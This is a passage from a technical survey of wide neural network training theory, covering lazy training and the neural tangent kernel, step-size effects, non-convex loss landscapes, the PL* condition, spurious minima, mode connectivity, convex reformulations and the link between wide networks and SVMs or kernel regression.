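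Their theorem guarantees a low loss within a set number of steps and, given enough data, a low test error, but not that the network and its kernel machine agree on new inputs. To show that agreement, *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) uses a proposition that the kernel stays close to its limit throughout training and across a whole region of inputs. The proposition again requires a width polynomial in n.

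### Output scale

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, give a criterion that does not mention width. They compare how much one gradient step lowers the loss with how much it changes the network's derivatives. Training is lazy, meaning that it stays close to that of the linearised model, if the loss falls substantially before the derivatives change. For squared loss, this happens when

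κ = ‖f(θ₀) − y‖ · ‖D²f(θ₀)‖ / ‖Df(θ₀)‖²

is much smaller than 1. Here f is the list of outputs on the training set, and Df and D²f are its first and second derivatives with respect to the weights.

The first factor is how far the outputs have to move. Dividing it by ‖Df‖ gives roughly how far the weights have to move. Multiplying by the curvature ‖D²f‖ gives the resulting change in the derivatives, and dividing by ‖Df‖ again expresses that change as a fraction of their initial size. A small κ is sufficient but not necessary for laziness.

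Now multiply the model by a constant α. Its first and second derivatives both grow by a factor of α, so

κ = (1/α) ‖αf(θ₀) − y‖ · ‖D²f(θ₀)‖ / ‖Df(θ₀)‖².

If the initial output is zero, κ falls as 1/α, so a large enough α makes any smooth model lazy. The two-weight network f = a·w·x, trained on the single example x = 1, y = 1, illustrates this. With both weights starting at 1, subtracting the initial output and multiplying by α gives the model α(aw − 1) at x = 1. Gradient flow keeps the two weights equal and stops at a² = 1 + 1/α. By then the tangent kernel, α²(a² + w²), has grown by a fraction 1/α, which is 100% when α = 1 and 1% when α = 100.

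The initial output must be zero here, because otherwise αf(θ₀) grows with α and κ levels off instead of going to zero. To ensure this, Chizat and colleagues either subtract the initial output or create neurons in pairs whose contributions cancel. Larger initial weights have a similar effect to a larger α. In a ReLU network with q layers of weights and no biases, multiplying every initial weight by c multiplies the output by c^q.

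In a wide network, the scale depends on the factor in front of the sum over neurons. If that factor is s(m), Chizat and colleagues bound the average of κ for a two-layer network by a constant times

1/√m + 1/(m·s(m)).

Both terms of the bound vanish as the width m grows if s(m) = 1/√m. With s(m) = 1/m, the second term stays at 1, so the bound no longer guarantees that the network becomes lazy, and the hidden features can keep changing at any width.

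The data also affect how much scale or width a network needs. κ uses the largest gradient, but some patterns of errors may have very small eigenvalues, and removing those errors moves the weights much further. Misiakiewicz and Montanari give a condition that accounts for this. Let D be the distance the linearised model travels to fit the data, σ the smallest singular value of Df, and M the fastest rate at which Df changes per unit of movement. If MD/σ is at most 1/4, the network has an exact fit close to that of its linearised model. Two nearly identical inputs with different labels make the condition harder to meet, because they make σ small and D large.

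A lazy model can still fit the training data poorly. For strongly convex losses, which include squared loss, Chizat and colleagues prove that a lazy model whose initial output is near zero reaches a global minimum exponentially fast, provided that small weight changes can move the n training outputs in every direction. If the model has too few weights for that, and the rank of Df is constant near the start, they prove that it still converges exponentially fast, but only to a local minimum. The outputs such a model can produce form a surface with fewer than n dimensions. Lazy training finds the best point on the part of this surface near the start, but weights farther away might fit much better.

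One experiment trained networks of 50 neurons to imitate a three-neuron network on 100-dimensional inputs. It used fresh samples at every step, so the number of constraints was effectively infinite. Stochastic gradient descent reached a low loss from small initial weights but stopped at a high loss from large ones, which is the lazy case.

### Architecture

Liu and colleagues give two examples of networks that do not become linear in their weights, however wide most of their layers are. In the first, a nonlinear function g is applied to the output of an ordinary wide network f. By the chain rule, the gradient of g(f) is g′(f)∇f, so the tangent kernel at an input x is g′(f(x))² times that of f. To fit the label, training has to change f(x) by an amount of order 1, which generally changes g′(f(x)) by order 1 too. If g is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1,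 this kernel value shrinks by a factor of about 640 when the output goes from 0.5 to 0.99.

Liu and colleagues confirmed the effect on 60 one-dimensional points from three classes, using networks with widths from 30 to a million. In one experiment, they measured the kernel before and after a final softmax, which turns the outputs into probabilities, during the same training run. As the width grew, the kernel before the softmax became nearly constant during training, while the kernel after it changed substantially at every width. Treating the softmax as part of the loss instead of the network therefore restores a constant kernel, but training is then no longer kernel regression with squared loss.

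The other example is a bottleneck, a narrow hidden layer between wide ones. In the extreme case, the bottleneck has one neuron, and the lower layers affect the output only through its value, b. The upper layers compute a random nonlinear function of b, and training the lower layers changes b by an amount of order 1. The lower part therefore acts like a network with a nonlinear output. Liu and colleagues prove for one such network that the model Hessian does not vanish as the other layers widen. In experiments with outer layers of 10,000 neurons and bottlenecks of 3 to 1,000, the change in the kernel fell roughly as one over the square root of the bottleneck's width, so the narrowest hidden layer sets the effective width.

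Gradient descent can still fit the data when the kernel changes during training, as long as the kernel stays well away from singular. Liu and colleagues prove that a wide enough network with output g(f) converges exponentially fast to zero loss if the slope of g never falls below some positive number. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) also covers networks with narrow layers, but its theorem guarantees only that training approaches a point where the gradient is zero, which need not be a global minimum.

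### Depth relative to width

All these limits keep the number of layers fixed while the width grows. If the depth grows as well, the random fluctuations of the layers multiply. Suppose the initial weights are normal and scaled so that a ReLU layer preserves the average squared length of its input. In a layer of width m, the actual ratio of squared lengths is random, with mean 1 and variance 5/m. The ratios of successive layers are independent, so after L layers the relative variance of the squared length is

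(1 + 5/m)ᴸ − 1 ≈ exp(5L/m) − 1.

At width 1,000 this is about 0.05 after ten layers, but more than 100 after a thousand. The tangent kernel depends on products of such lengths and fluctuates in a similar way. Boris Hanin and Mihai Nica proved in 2019 that the kernel's standard deviation in a random ReLU network is exponential in the ratio of depth to width. They found the same dependence for its average change in the first training step. If depth and width go to infinity together at a fixed ratio, the kernel therefore stays random and changes during training, even though the number of weights per example grows without limit.

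At fixed depth, the corrections are much smaller. Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, write the change in the kernel as an equation of its own. For a loss averaged over the examples,

dΘₜ(x, z)/dt = −(1/n) Σᵢ K₃(x, z, xᵢ) rᵢ,

where K₃ is a function of three inputs. It changes according to a function K₄ of four inputs, and so on without end. Up to logarithmic factors, K₃ starts at order 1/m and K₄ stays at that order, so after time t the kernel changes at a rate of at most order (1 + t)/m. This explains why Lee and colleagues measured changes close to 1/m when their theory guaranteed only 1/√m.

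Huang and Yau also use these estimates to lower the sufficient width to about (n/λ)³, where n is the number of training examples and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel matrix. Their results require smooth nonlinearities and hold only up to a training time that grows with the width. Truncating the neural tangent hierarchy at a higher level describes a network more accurately when its kernel changes slightly during training.

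### Step size

With a fixed kernel, one gradient descent step of size η multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. The error grows without limit if η exceeds 2/λ for the largest eigenvalue. Convergence proofs use much smaller steps. Du and colleagues, for example, take η of order λ₀/n². *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* observes that such proofs usually need a step size inversely proportional to the width m. This applies to networks that have the factor 1/√m in their initial weights instead of in the output formula. Their kernel grows in proportion to m, so the largest stable step size shrinks in proportion to 1/m.

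A real network can survive steps that would make its linearised model diverge. Consider f = ⟨a, w⟩/√m, with m hidden neurons and no nonlinearity, trained on the single input x = 1 with target 0. Its tangent kernel is λ = (‖a‖² + ‖w‖²)/m, and one step of gradient descent on squared loss changes the two quantities exactly as follows:

f → f(1 − ηλ + η²f²/m)

λ → λ − (ηf²/m)(4 − ηλ).

Suppose m = 1,000, f = 1 and λ = 2, so that the linearised model is stable for η below 1. With η = 0.5, the first step removes nearly all the error and changes the kernel by less than 0.1%. With η = 1.5, the output roughly doubles in size at each of the first few steps and reaches about 19 after five. By then f²/m is no longer small, and the kernel drops quickly. Once ηλ falls below 2, the output shrinks again, and training converges with a kernel of about 0.12, a sixteenth of its initial value.

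Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues called this behaviour a catapult in 2020, because training is thrown out of a sharply curved region into a flatter one. They also observed it in deep networks. In the simple model, it occurs for step sizes between 2/λ and about 4/λ. Greater width delays it, because the output must double more times before f² is comparable with m, but the kernel still eventually falls by a large fraction.

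A step size that is safe at the start can also become too large later. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained networks by full-batch gradient descent with step size η and tracked the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian. It typically rose to about 2/η and then hovered just above that value, while the loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. They called this the edge of stability. In the kernel regime with squared loss, the sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of a constant kernel matrix, so it cannot rise. A substantial rise therefore shows that training has left the kernel regime, even if the sharpness is still below 2/η.

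### Scale or structure?

Chizat and colleagues argue that wide networks become linear mainly because of the model's scale, which researchers often choose without noticing, and less because of the number of parameters. Liu and colleagues reply that the linearity comes from the vanishing Hessian, which depends on the network's structure, and that rescaling a model produces a different regime.

Their reply splits κ into two parts, the distance to the labels and the curvature ratio ‖D²f‖/‖Df‖². Training αf towards the labels y is equivalent to training f towards y/α, so a large α shrinks the labels but does not change the curvature ratio of f. In the setting of Jacot and colleagues, the labels are of ordinary size and a wide network's initial output is of order 1, so the distance to the labels stays of order 1. κ becomes small in this setting because the curvature ratio falls as 1/√m.

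Part of this disagreement is over how to describe the same effect. Multiplying f by α divides its curvature ratio by α, so we can equally say that rescaling reduces the curvature ratio and leaves the labels unchanged. A two-layer network with the factor 1/√m is √m times the same network with the factor 1/m, whose curvature ratio stays of order 1 at any width. The decline that Liu and colleagues attribute to structure therefore depends on the scale as well. They are right that moving the factor 1/√m from the formula into the initial weights makes no difference, but replacing it with 1/m does.

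A wide network with a bottleneck can have the standard scale and still not become linear, so scale is not the whole explanation either. But if its nonlinearities are smooth, subtracting its initial output and multiplying the result by a large constant α makes it lazy, by the theorem of Chizat and colleagues. The two groups describe different limits. Increasing α makes any smooth model with zero initial output lazy, whatever its size. Increasing the width m works even when the initial output is not zero, but only at a suitable scale and only for networks without a nonlinear output or a bottleneck.

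Liu and colleagues' account explains ordinary wide networks more directly, since their outputs are not multiplied by a large constant. Chizat and colleagues accept that networks with standard initial weights become lazy as all their layers widen. They add that very large networks with more than two layers can hardly avoid such weights, because initial weights at other scales make the initial gradients explode or vanish. But they doubt that the networks that perform well in practice are near this limit.

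## Does adding parameters make the loss surface smoother or convex?

Extra parameters do not make a neural network's loss convex. An overparameterised loss is usually non-convex even in a tiny neighbourhood of a global minimum, where the loss of a smaller model is often convex. People also say that extra parameters make the loss surface "smoother", which can mean at least four things:

- The network is nearly linear in its weights around a random start. Theorists have proved this for wide networks with a suitable scaling and architecture.
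- The loss Hessian is smaller. This is generally false of its largest eigenvalue.
- Spurious local minima, which are local minima that are not global, become rarer. This is true in several settings, but very wide networks can still have them.
- The global minima join up into one connected set. Proofs of this exist for networks above certain widths.

Gradient descent can find a global minimum without a convex loss if the loss satisfies PL*, a weaker condition on the size of the gradient.

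### The minima form a curved set

The two-weight network from earlier, written here as f(x) = abx, has the loss L = ½(ab − 1)² when trained on the single example x = 1, y = 1. The global minima of this loss form the hyperbola ab = 1.

The global minima of a convex function form a convex set, meaning the set contains the line segment between any two of its points. The minima here form the hyperbola ab = 1, which is not a convex set. For example, (1.1, 0.909) and (0.909, 1.1) are both minima, but at their midpoint ab is about 1.009 and the loss is positive. Every neighbourhood of a minimum, however small, contains such pairs, so the loss is not convex there.

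The loss Hessian leads to the same conclusion. Its diagonal entries are b² and a², and its off-diagonal entries are 2ab − 1. At a = b = 1.1 these are 1.21 and 1.42, so the eigenvalues are 2.63 and −0.21. The negative eigenvalue corresponds to the direction in which a rises and b falls by the same amount. For example, a step from (1.1, 1.1) to (1.2, 1.0) lowers the product from 1.21 to 1.20, closer to its target. On the line a = b = t, the eigenvalues are 3t² − 1 and 1 − t², and the second is negative for every t above 1, however close to 1.

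Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2021), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, extend this to models with p weights and n examples. For squared loss, the loss Hessian is

JᵀJ + Σᵢ rᵢHᵢ,

where J is the n by p matrix of the outputs' derivatives, rᵢ is the residual on example i, and Hᵢ is the model Hessian at that example. The term JᵀJ never has negative curvature, and it is exactly flat in at least p − n directions. At an exact fit the residuals are zero, so the sum disappears. A small step away makes the residuals nonzero, and a step the opposite way reverses their signs and therefore the curvature they add. On one side or the other, some direction that was flat generally curves downwards.

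Liu and colleagues prove that the loss is not convex in any neighbourhood of an exact fit if J is nonzero there and at least one Hᵢ has rank above 2n. The rank condition is not necessary, since the two-weight example is also non-convex near an exact fit, with rank 2 and n = 1. A model with fewer weights than examples typically has isolated minima with positive curvature in every direction, so its loss is convex close to each one. Adding weights until the model can fit every example removes this local convexity.

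### The size of the loss Hessian

In the kernel regime, the loss of a very wide network is almost convex near its starting point. The only source of negative curvature in the formula is the sum Σᵢ rᵢHᵢ. In a wide network of the standard kind, the norm of each model Hessian Hᵢ falls as 1/√m within a fixed distance of the start, so with n fixed the most negative eigenvalue of the loss Hessian shrinks towards zero at the same rate. The network is also almost linear in its weights in this region. Its linearised model has an exactly convex loss, whose minima form a flat plane instead of a curved surface.

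The term JᵀJ does not shrink with width, because its nonzero eigenvalues are those of the tangent kernel matrix JJᵀ. For the wide ReLU network with two inputs at right angles, these are 1.159 and 0.841, whether the network has ten thousand neurons or ten million. The largest curvature of the loss is therefore about the same at any large width. If the factor 1/√m is in the initial weights instead of the output formula, the largest curvature grows in proportion to m. Outside the kernel regime, the curvature often rises during training, up to the edge of stability.

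Extra weights add flat directions to the loss surface. A network with 785,000 weights that exactly fits the 60,000 training images of MNIST has a loss Hessian with at least 725,000 zero eigenvalues. The average curvature falls as the network grows, but the curvature in the direction of greatest curvature, which limits the step size, does not.

### The PL* condition

In the two-weight example, the squared length of the gradient is

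‖∇L‖² = (a² + b²)(ab − 1)² = 2(a² + b²)L.

Away from the origin, the gradient can be small only if the loss is small too. The PL* condition, a variant of one named after Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz, turns this into a general requirement. A loss satisfies it in a region if, for some constant μ > 0,

‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ μL(θ) at every θ in the region.

Any zero-gradient point in the region must then have zero loss, so the region has no local minima or saddle points with positive loss.

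Under gradient flow the loss changes at the rate −‖∇L‖², which is at most −μL, so L(t) ≤ L(0)exp(−μt). This holds only while the weights stay in the region, so we also need to know how far they travel. The square root of the loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖²/(2√L), which by PL* is at least ½√μ‖∇L‖. Since the weights move at speed ‖∇L‖, the whole path has length at most

2√(L(0)/μ).

If PL* holds in a ball of this radius around the starting point, gradient flow never leaves the ball and converges to zero loss. This also proves that the ball contains an exact fit, which we cannot prove by counting weights and equations. Liu and colleagues prove similar results for gradient descent with small enough steps and for stochastic gradient descent, though the stochastic result uses a larger ball and holds with high probability.

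The loss Hessian has a negative eigenvalue at (1.1, 1.1), but PL* holds with μ = 3.9 in a ball of radius 0.15 around that point, which is just large enough for the argument. Gradient flow from there moves in a straight line to (1, 1), a distance of 0.141. The negative curvature doesn't prevent convergence, because it only means that a small step perpendicular to this path would also lower the loss.

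For squared loss, the condition has a direct link to the tangent kernel. If **Θ** is the kernel matrix at the current weights and λ its smallest eigenvalue, then

‖∇L‖² = rᵀ**Θ**r ≥ λ‖r‖² = 2λL.

PL* therefore holds with μ = 2λ₀ wherever the smallest eigenvalue is at least λ₀, however much the kernel changes, so fast convergence is not evidence that a network is in the kernel regime. In the two-weight example, the tangent kernel is a² + b². Gradient flow from (0.1, 0.1) also ends at (1, 1), so the kernel grows a hundredfold, from 0.02 to 2, and training still succeeds. Training the linearised model around (0.1, 0.1) would instead lead to a = b = 5.05, where the actual network outputs 25.5 instead of 1.

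In this example, gradient flow reaches an exact fit from every starting point except those on the line a = −b. It keeps a² − b² constant, so from that line it converges to the origin. In general, PL* fails near weights at which J has rank below n. Liu and colleagues count equations to argue that such weights usually form a set with p − n + 1 fewer dimensions than the weight space, so each extra weight makes them rarer. If p is less than n, the kernel matrix is singular everywhere, and PL* cannot hold for every set of labels.

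The counting argument shows that the smallest eigenvalue is usually positive, but not that it is large enough to be useful. To illustrate how extra parameters help, Liu and colleagues take J to be a matrix of random normal entries. By a known result, the expected logarithm of the ratio between the kernel's largest and smallest eigenvalues is then at most 2 ln(p/(p − n + 1)) + 5. For 60,000 examples, the bound is 27 when p = n and 6.4 when p = 2n. The derivatives of real networks are much more structured than random entries, so these numbers only suggest a trend.

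For actual networks, Liu and colleagues prove that PL* holds with high probability within any fixed radius R of a random starting point, provided the network is wide enough and its kernel matrix is invertible at that point. Their proof relies on the model's Hessian vanishing as width grows, a tool they describe as powerful but somewhat crude. With three hidden layers, the sufficient width grows as R²⁰, so doubling the radius multiplies that width by about a million.

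More recent work has tried to weaken these assumptions. *A Local Polyak-Lojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* (2025) observes that most earlier proofs need infinitely small steps, infinite width, large initial weights or squared loss. It derives a local version of the condition for overparameterised linear models, which include f = abx. *From Sublinear to Linear* (2025) shows that PL* holds in a local region for a nonlinear network of finite width if the network's tangent kernel meets a certain condition.

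Very large models often have about as many training constraints as weights, so an exact fit may not exist. For such models, Liu and colleagues suggest requiring the PL* inequality only while the loss is above some threshold ε. Gradient descent then still reduces the loss to ε exponentially fast. They conjecture that many large systems look overparameterised in this way along the path that training follows before practitioners stop it.

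All these guarantees are local. *Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2025) notes that the squared loss of a neural network need not satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality over the whole weight space. The loss cannot satisfy it everywhere if the surface has a spurious minimum.

### Spurious minima and a few extra neurons

A common way to look for spurious minima is to train a student network to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. If the student has at least as many neurons as the teacher, it can reach zero loss, so any local minimum with positive loss is spurious. In the studies described next, the loss is an average over normally distributed inputs, which amounts to an infinite training set. A student in these studies counts as overparameterised if it has more neurons than the teacher, even though it has far fewer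 weights than there are examples.

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, used teacher networks whose k neurons have perpendicular weight vectors of length 1, with every output weight fixed at 1. They ran gradient descent until it stopped at a point with positive loss, an almost zero gradient and upward curvature in every direction. They then used exact computer arithmetic and a Taylor expansion to show that the loss was higher everywhere on a small sphere around that point. A local minimum must therefore lie inside the sphere, and the loss there was too high for it to be global.

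"Spurious Local Minima Are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks" proves that spurious minima exist when the student and teacher are the same size, from 6 to 20 neurons, and the teacher's weight vectors are at right angles to each other. In high dimensions the result extends to nearly all teachers with randomly drawn weights, because random vectors are then almost at right angles. Gradient descent ended near a spurious minimum more often in larger networks. Out of 1,000 random starts, it did so in 0.3% of runs with 6 neurons, 34.6% with 10 and 94% with 20. Adding one neuron to the student cut the rate to 0.1% for a teacher of 10 neurons, but only to 49.1% for a teacher of 19. With two or more extra neurons and students of up to 20 neurons, no run ended in a spurious minimum.

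In the smallest example of a spurious minimum, five of the six student neurons nearly match five teacher neurons, but the sixth points away from its target. The other five lean slightly towards that target to compensate, which removes the gradient that would turn the sixth neuron around. The loss at this minimum is 0.025, about 2.5% of the loss of the best constant prediction, so a spurious minimum can still fit quite well.

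*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, April 2026) describes these minima for inputs of any dimension. The loss depends only on the inner products among the student and teacher weight vectors, so a small set of equations in those inner products locates the minima exactly. The minima fall into families according to how many student neurons point away from their targets. The table shows where gradient flow ended from 10,000 random starts with a teacher of 17 neurons.

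| Reversed student neurons | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

One extra neuron destabilises the minima with a single reversed neuron, but some minima with two or more still exist. These are new arrangements that use the extra neuron, so adding an idle neuron to an old minimum does not produce them. Success rates depend on the training procedure. In a separate comparison of optimisers, Huang and colleagues found that gradient descent reached the global minimum in 64% of runs with one extra neuron and 78% with two. When the output weights were also trained, the rates were 68% and 99%.

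Adding neurons does not always remove every spurious minimum, although these experiments might suggest that enough of them would. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*. Their teacher has two inputs and three neurons of equal strength, whose weight vectors point at angles of 0, 150 and 240 degrees. With this teacher, the loss has a spurious local minimum for every student with three or more neurons. Generative AI played a large part in finding the proofs, and the proof assistant Lean checked every step by computer.

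The construction of the minimum for a wide student network starts from a minimum for three neurons and splits one of them into several copies that point in the same direction and share its output. In other cases, splitting a neuron can turn a minimum into a saddle point, from which training can escape. Here the loss curves upward when the copies' directions separate, so the point remains a minimum in the wider network. The theorem shows that this minimum exists, but not how often gradient descent reaches it.

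Zimmermann and colleagues found that changing the architecture can remove such minima. A ReLU is half an absolute value plus half a linear function, max(0, z) = ½|z| + ½z, and for normally distributed inputs the loss splits into one term for each part. Adding a trainable linear connection from the inputs straight to the output lets the network match the linear part separately. Every local minimum with non-negative student output weights then has zero loss, provided that the student is at least as wide as the teacher and that the teacher also has this connection, has positive output weights and has all its weight vectors in one plane. They conjecture that the result holds even when the vectors don't lie in one plane.

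### Finite training sets

Spurious minima also persist at any width when the training set is finite. The easiest to find occur when a whole ReLU layer outputs zero on every training input. The network's output is then constant and unaffected by small changes to the hidden weights, so the best constant prediction is a local minimum. Christof and Kowalczyk (2022), in *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima*, prove a general version for any depth and any non-constant target. These minima form a set of dimension at least p − 1, so almost all the weights are free to vary. A related theorem covers activations with a sloping straight segment, such as leaky ReLU, when every hidden layer has at least two neurons. All the neurons can then operate on their straight segments, which makes the best linear fit a local minimum.

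Adding neurons makes a random start much less likely to land in the bad minima where every hidden neuron is silent, though those minima still exist. If each neuron in a single hidden layer independently has a 10% chance of being silent on the whole training set, all neurons in a layer of 100 are silent with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues (2023), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape*, measure how much of the weight space is free of bad minima. In a two-layer ReLU network, each neuron is either active or silent on each training input, and these activation patterns divide the weight space into regions. If J has rank n throughout a region, any point there with zero gradient is a global minimum, because Jᵀr = 0 forces the residuals r to be zero. For almost every dataset, this holds for all but a fraction ε of the possible activation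 patterns, as long as md ≥ n and m is at least of order log(n/(εd)).

The condition md ≥ n requires only 77 neurons for MNIST, because the kernel matrix only has to be invertible. However, the proof counts all 2^(nm) patterns, and if there are more examples than input coordinates, most of those patterns cannot occur for any choice of weights. The exceptional fraction could then include every region that exists. Karhadkar and colleagues avoid this problem for one-dimensional inputs by counting only the regions that exist, which raises the sufficient width to order n log(n/ε). With additional assumptions on the data, they also bound the volume of the bad regions. None of these results shows which regions training passes through.

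### When global minima join up

In the two-weight example, the hyperbola ab = 1 has two separate branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Adding a second neuron connects them. The network is now f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, and (a₁, b₁) can move from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) at zero loss, with the second neuron's weights starting and ending at zero. First, a₂b₂ rises from 0 to 1 as a₁b₁ falls from 1 to 0. Once a₁ and b₁ are both zero, they can become negative, with a₁b₁ rising back to 1 as a₂b₂ falls to 0. The set of minima is now connected but still curved, since the midpoint of the straight line between these two solutions is the origin, where the loss is ½.

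Theorists have proved similar results for general networks. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) cites a 2021 proof by Şimşek and colleagues that one extra neuron per layer can turn separate minima into a single connected set. Nguyen also proved in 2021 that one layer of n + 1 neurons, where n is the number of training examples, is enough to connect every sublevel set (all weight settings with a loss at or below a chosen value). *When Are Solutions Connected in Deep Networks?* (2021) reduces the width needed for connected solutions to order √n, under its own assumptions. For MNIST, √n is about 245.

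If the sublevel sets are connected, a path leads from any spurious minimum to a global one without the loss ever rising above its starting value. Spurious minima can still exist at every width, because the path may begin with a long flat stretch. Suppose a two-layer ReLU network is stuck with all its neurons inactive on the training data. We can set its output weights to zero, then move its hidden weights until the neurons are active again, without changing the loss. If the network has at least n neurons, we can choose the hidden weights so that adjusting only the output weights is enough to fit all n training examples. The loss is convex in the output weights, so it falls steadily along the straight line to that fit. Gradient descent will not follow this path, because the gradient at the starting point is zero.

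Experiments have found connected minima in ordinary trained networks too, a phenomenon called mode connectivity. As *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) explains, researchers train a network twice from different random starts, then look for a path of nearly constant loss between the two solutions. The paths are often simple, and *Exploring Neural Network Landscapes* (2024) reports that two straight segments are enough to connect the solutions in sufficiently overparameterised networks.

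Sometimes a single straight line of low loss joins two solutions once their neurons have been matched up. Reordering a network's hidden neurons moves it to a different point in weight space without changing its function. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) proves that, after a suitable reordering, such a line joins two wide enough two-layer networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, with high probability. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* finds in experiments that very wide networks do not need the reordering if one rescales the outputs of the networks along the line. The loss then looks convex along the line between two typical solutions, but this does not make it convex elsewhere.

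### Exact convex programmes

Some training problems become convex after a change of variables. Add weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, to the two-weight example:

½(ab − 1)² + (λ/2)(a² + b²).

Only the product u = ab affects the output. For a given u, the penalty is smallest when a and b are equal in size, and it then equals λ|u|. The problem reduces to minimising ½(u − 1)² + λ|u|, which is convex in u. With λ = 0.1 the solution is u = 0.9, which corresponds to two solutions of the original problem, a = b = 0.949 and a = b = −0.949.

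Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen extended this idea to two-layer ReLU networks in 2020. Dwaraknath, Ergen and Pilanci (2023), in *Fixing the NTK*, set out the construction. It begins by listing every pattern in which a single neuron can be active or silent on the n training inputs. Once we know a neuron's pattern, its output on the training set is a linear function of its weights. Let X be the n by d matrix of inputs, and let Dᵢ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each input on which pattern i is active and a 0 for each of the others. Training with weight decay is then equivalent to minimising

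½‖Σᵢ DᵢX(uᵢ − vᵢ) − y‖² + λ Σᵢ (‖uᵢ‖ + ‖vᵢ‖),

where y is the list of targets and linear constraints ensure that each uᵢ and vᵢ really produces pattern i. The vector uᵢ combines the neurons that have this pattern and a positive output weight, and vᵢ those with a negative one. The objective and the constraints are both convex, and the penalty tends to set most of the vectors to exactly zero.

This convexity does not come from the kernel regime. The programme is exact for a network of finite width, provided it has enough neurons to represent the solution. *Convex Formulations for Training Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) derives a different exact programme and makes the same contrast with the NTK. The loss as a function of the original weights remains non-convex, so gradient descent on those weights may still end up somewhere other than the solution of the convex problem. (In the mean-field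 limit of infinite width, the loss is also convex as a function of the distribution of neurons, though not of their individual weights.)

The main difficulty is the number of patterns, which is 2 Σₖ C(n − 1, k) for inputs in general position, with k running from 0 to d − 1. A hundred examples have 200 patterns in two dimensions but nearly 4 trillion in ten. *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (2024) notes in its survey of earlier work that training even one ReLU neuron to optimality is NP-hard, so some computational burden of this kind is probably unavoidable. The survey also lists exact convex programmes for convolutional networks, transformers and deeper networks.

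Dwaraknath and colleagues connect the convex programme to the NTK through a simplified network called a gated ReLU network, in which separate gate vectors decide when each neuron is active. This change removes the programme's constraints. Each activation pattern has its own kernel, equal to ⟨x, z⟩ if the pattern is active on both inputs x and z, and 0 otherwise. Solving the convex programme is equivalent to choosing a weighted average of these kernels and performing kernel regression with it.

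The NTK of a gated network is one such average. It weights each pattern by the probability that a random gate vector produces it, without using the labels. Solving the convex programme instead gives the weights that best fit the labels under the penalty, so the NTK can never achieve a lower value of the same training objective, although it might predict better on new inputs. Dwaraknath and colleagues can start from the NTK's weights and reach the optimal ones by repeatedly solving a regression and then giving more weight to the patterns that contributed most to the fit. Each regression has a fixed kernel, but the final kernel depends on the labels, so a convex training problem need not produce a kernel machine whose kernel was fixed in advance.

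## Is the result an SVM or a regression?

A constant kernel makes a wide network linear in its weights, and the loss and any penalty on the weights determine which kernel machine it becomes. Squared loss without a penalty gives kernel regression with the NTK. Hinge loss with a penalty on the squared distance of the weights from their starting point gives an SVM with the same kernel. Most practical classifiers use logistic loss or its multi-class version, cross-entropy. With logistic loss, a linear model approaches an SVM very slowly, and a network of finite width leaves the kernel regime before it gets there.

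### Two matching equations

Chen and colleagues worked out how an SVM's output changes under gradient flow. For the objective ½‖β‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ)), the chain rule gives

df(x)/dt = −f(x) + C Σᵢ sᵢyᵢK(x, xᵢ),

where sᵢ is 1 while yᵢf(xᵢ) is below 1, and 0 afterwards. The first term comes from the penalty, which shrinks β and therefore every output. The second comes from the hinge loss, which pushes each example towards its correct side with constant strength until it reaches the margin.

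For the network, they put the penalty on the output weights alone. Let W be the list of output weights divided by √m, so that f(x) is the inner product of W with the last hidden layer's activations. With the objective ½‖W‖² plus the same hinge terms, they obtain

df(x)/dt = −f(x) + C Σᵢ sᵢyᵢΘₜ(x, xᵢ).

If the tangent kernel Θₜ stays at its initial value and the two models start with the same outputs, the equations are identical and the outputs agree at all times.

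The SVM equation also shows how training examples drop out. If f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢK(x, xᵢ), each coefficient follows dαᵢ/dt = −αᵢ + Csᵢyᵢ. Once an example is beyond the margin, its coefficient decays exponentially to zero. If an example ends exactly on the margin, its coefficient must be between 0 and C in size, and sᵢ keeps it there by repeatedly switching on and off.

Training with a different loss ℓ gives a different kernel machine. With a penalty of strength λ in place of the constant C, the equation becomes df(x)/dt = −λf(x) − Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢΘₜ(x, xᵢ), where ℓ′ᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to f(xᵢ). Chen and colleagues list the following matches between losses and kernel machines.

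| Penalty strength | Loss on one example | Kernel machine |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | (y − f)² | Kernel regression |
| λ → 0 | max(0, 1 − yf) | Hard-margin SVM, which allows no violations |
| λ > 0 | max(0, 1 − yf) | Soft-margin SVM |
| λ > 0 | max(0, 1 − yf)² | SVM with squared violations |
| λ > 0 | max(0, \|y − f\| − ε) | Support vector regression |
| λ > 0 | (y − f)² | Kernel ridge regression |
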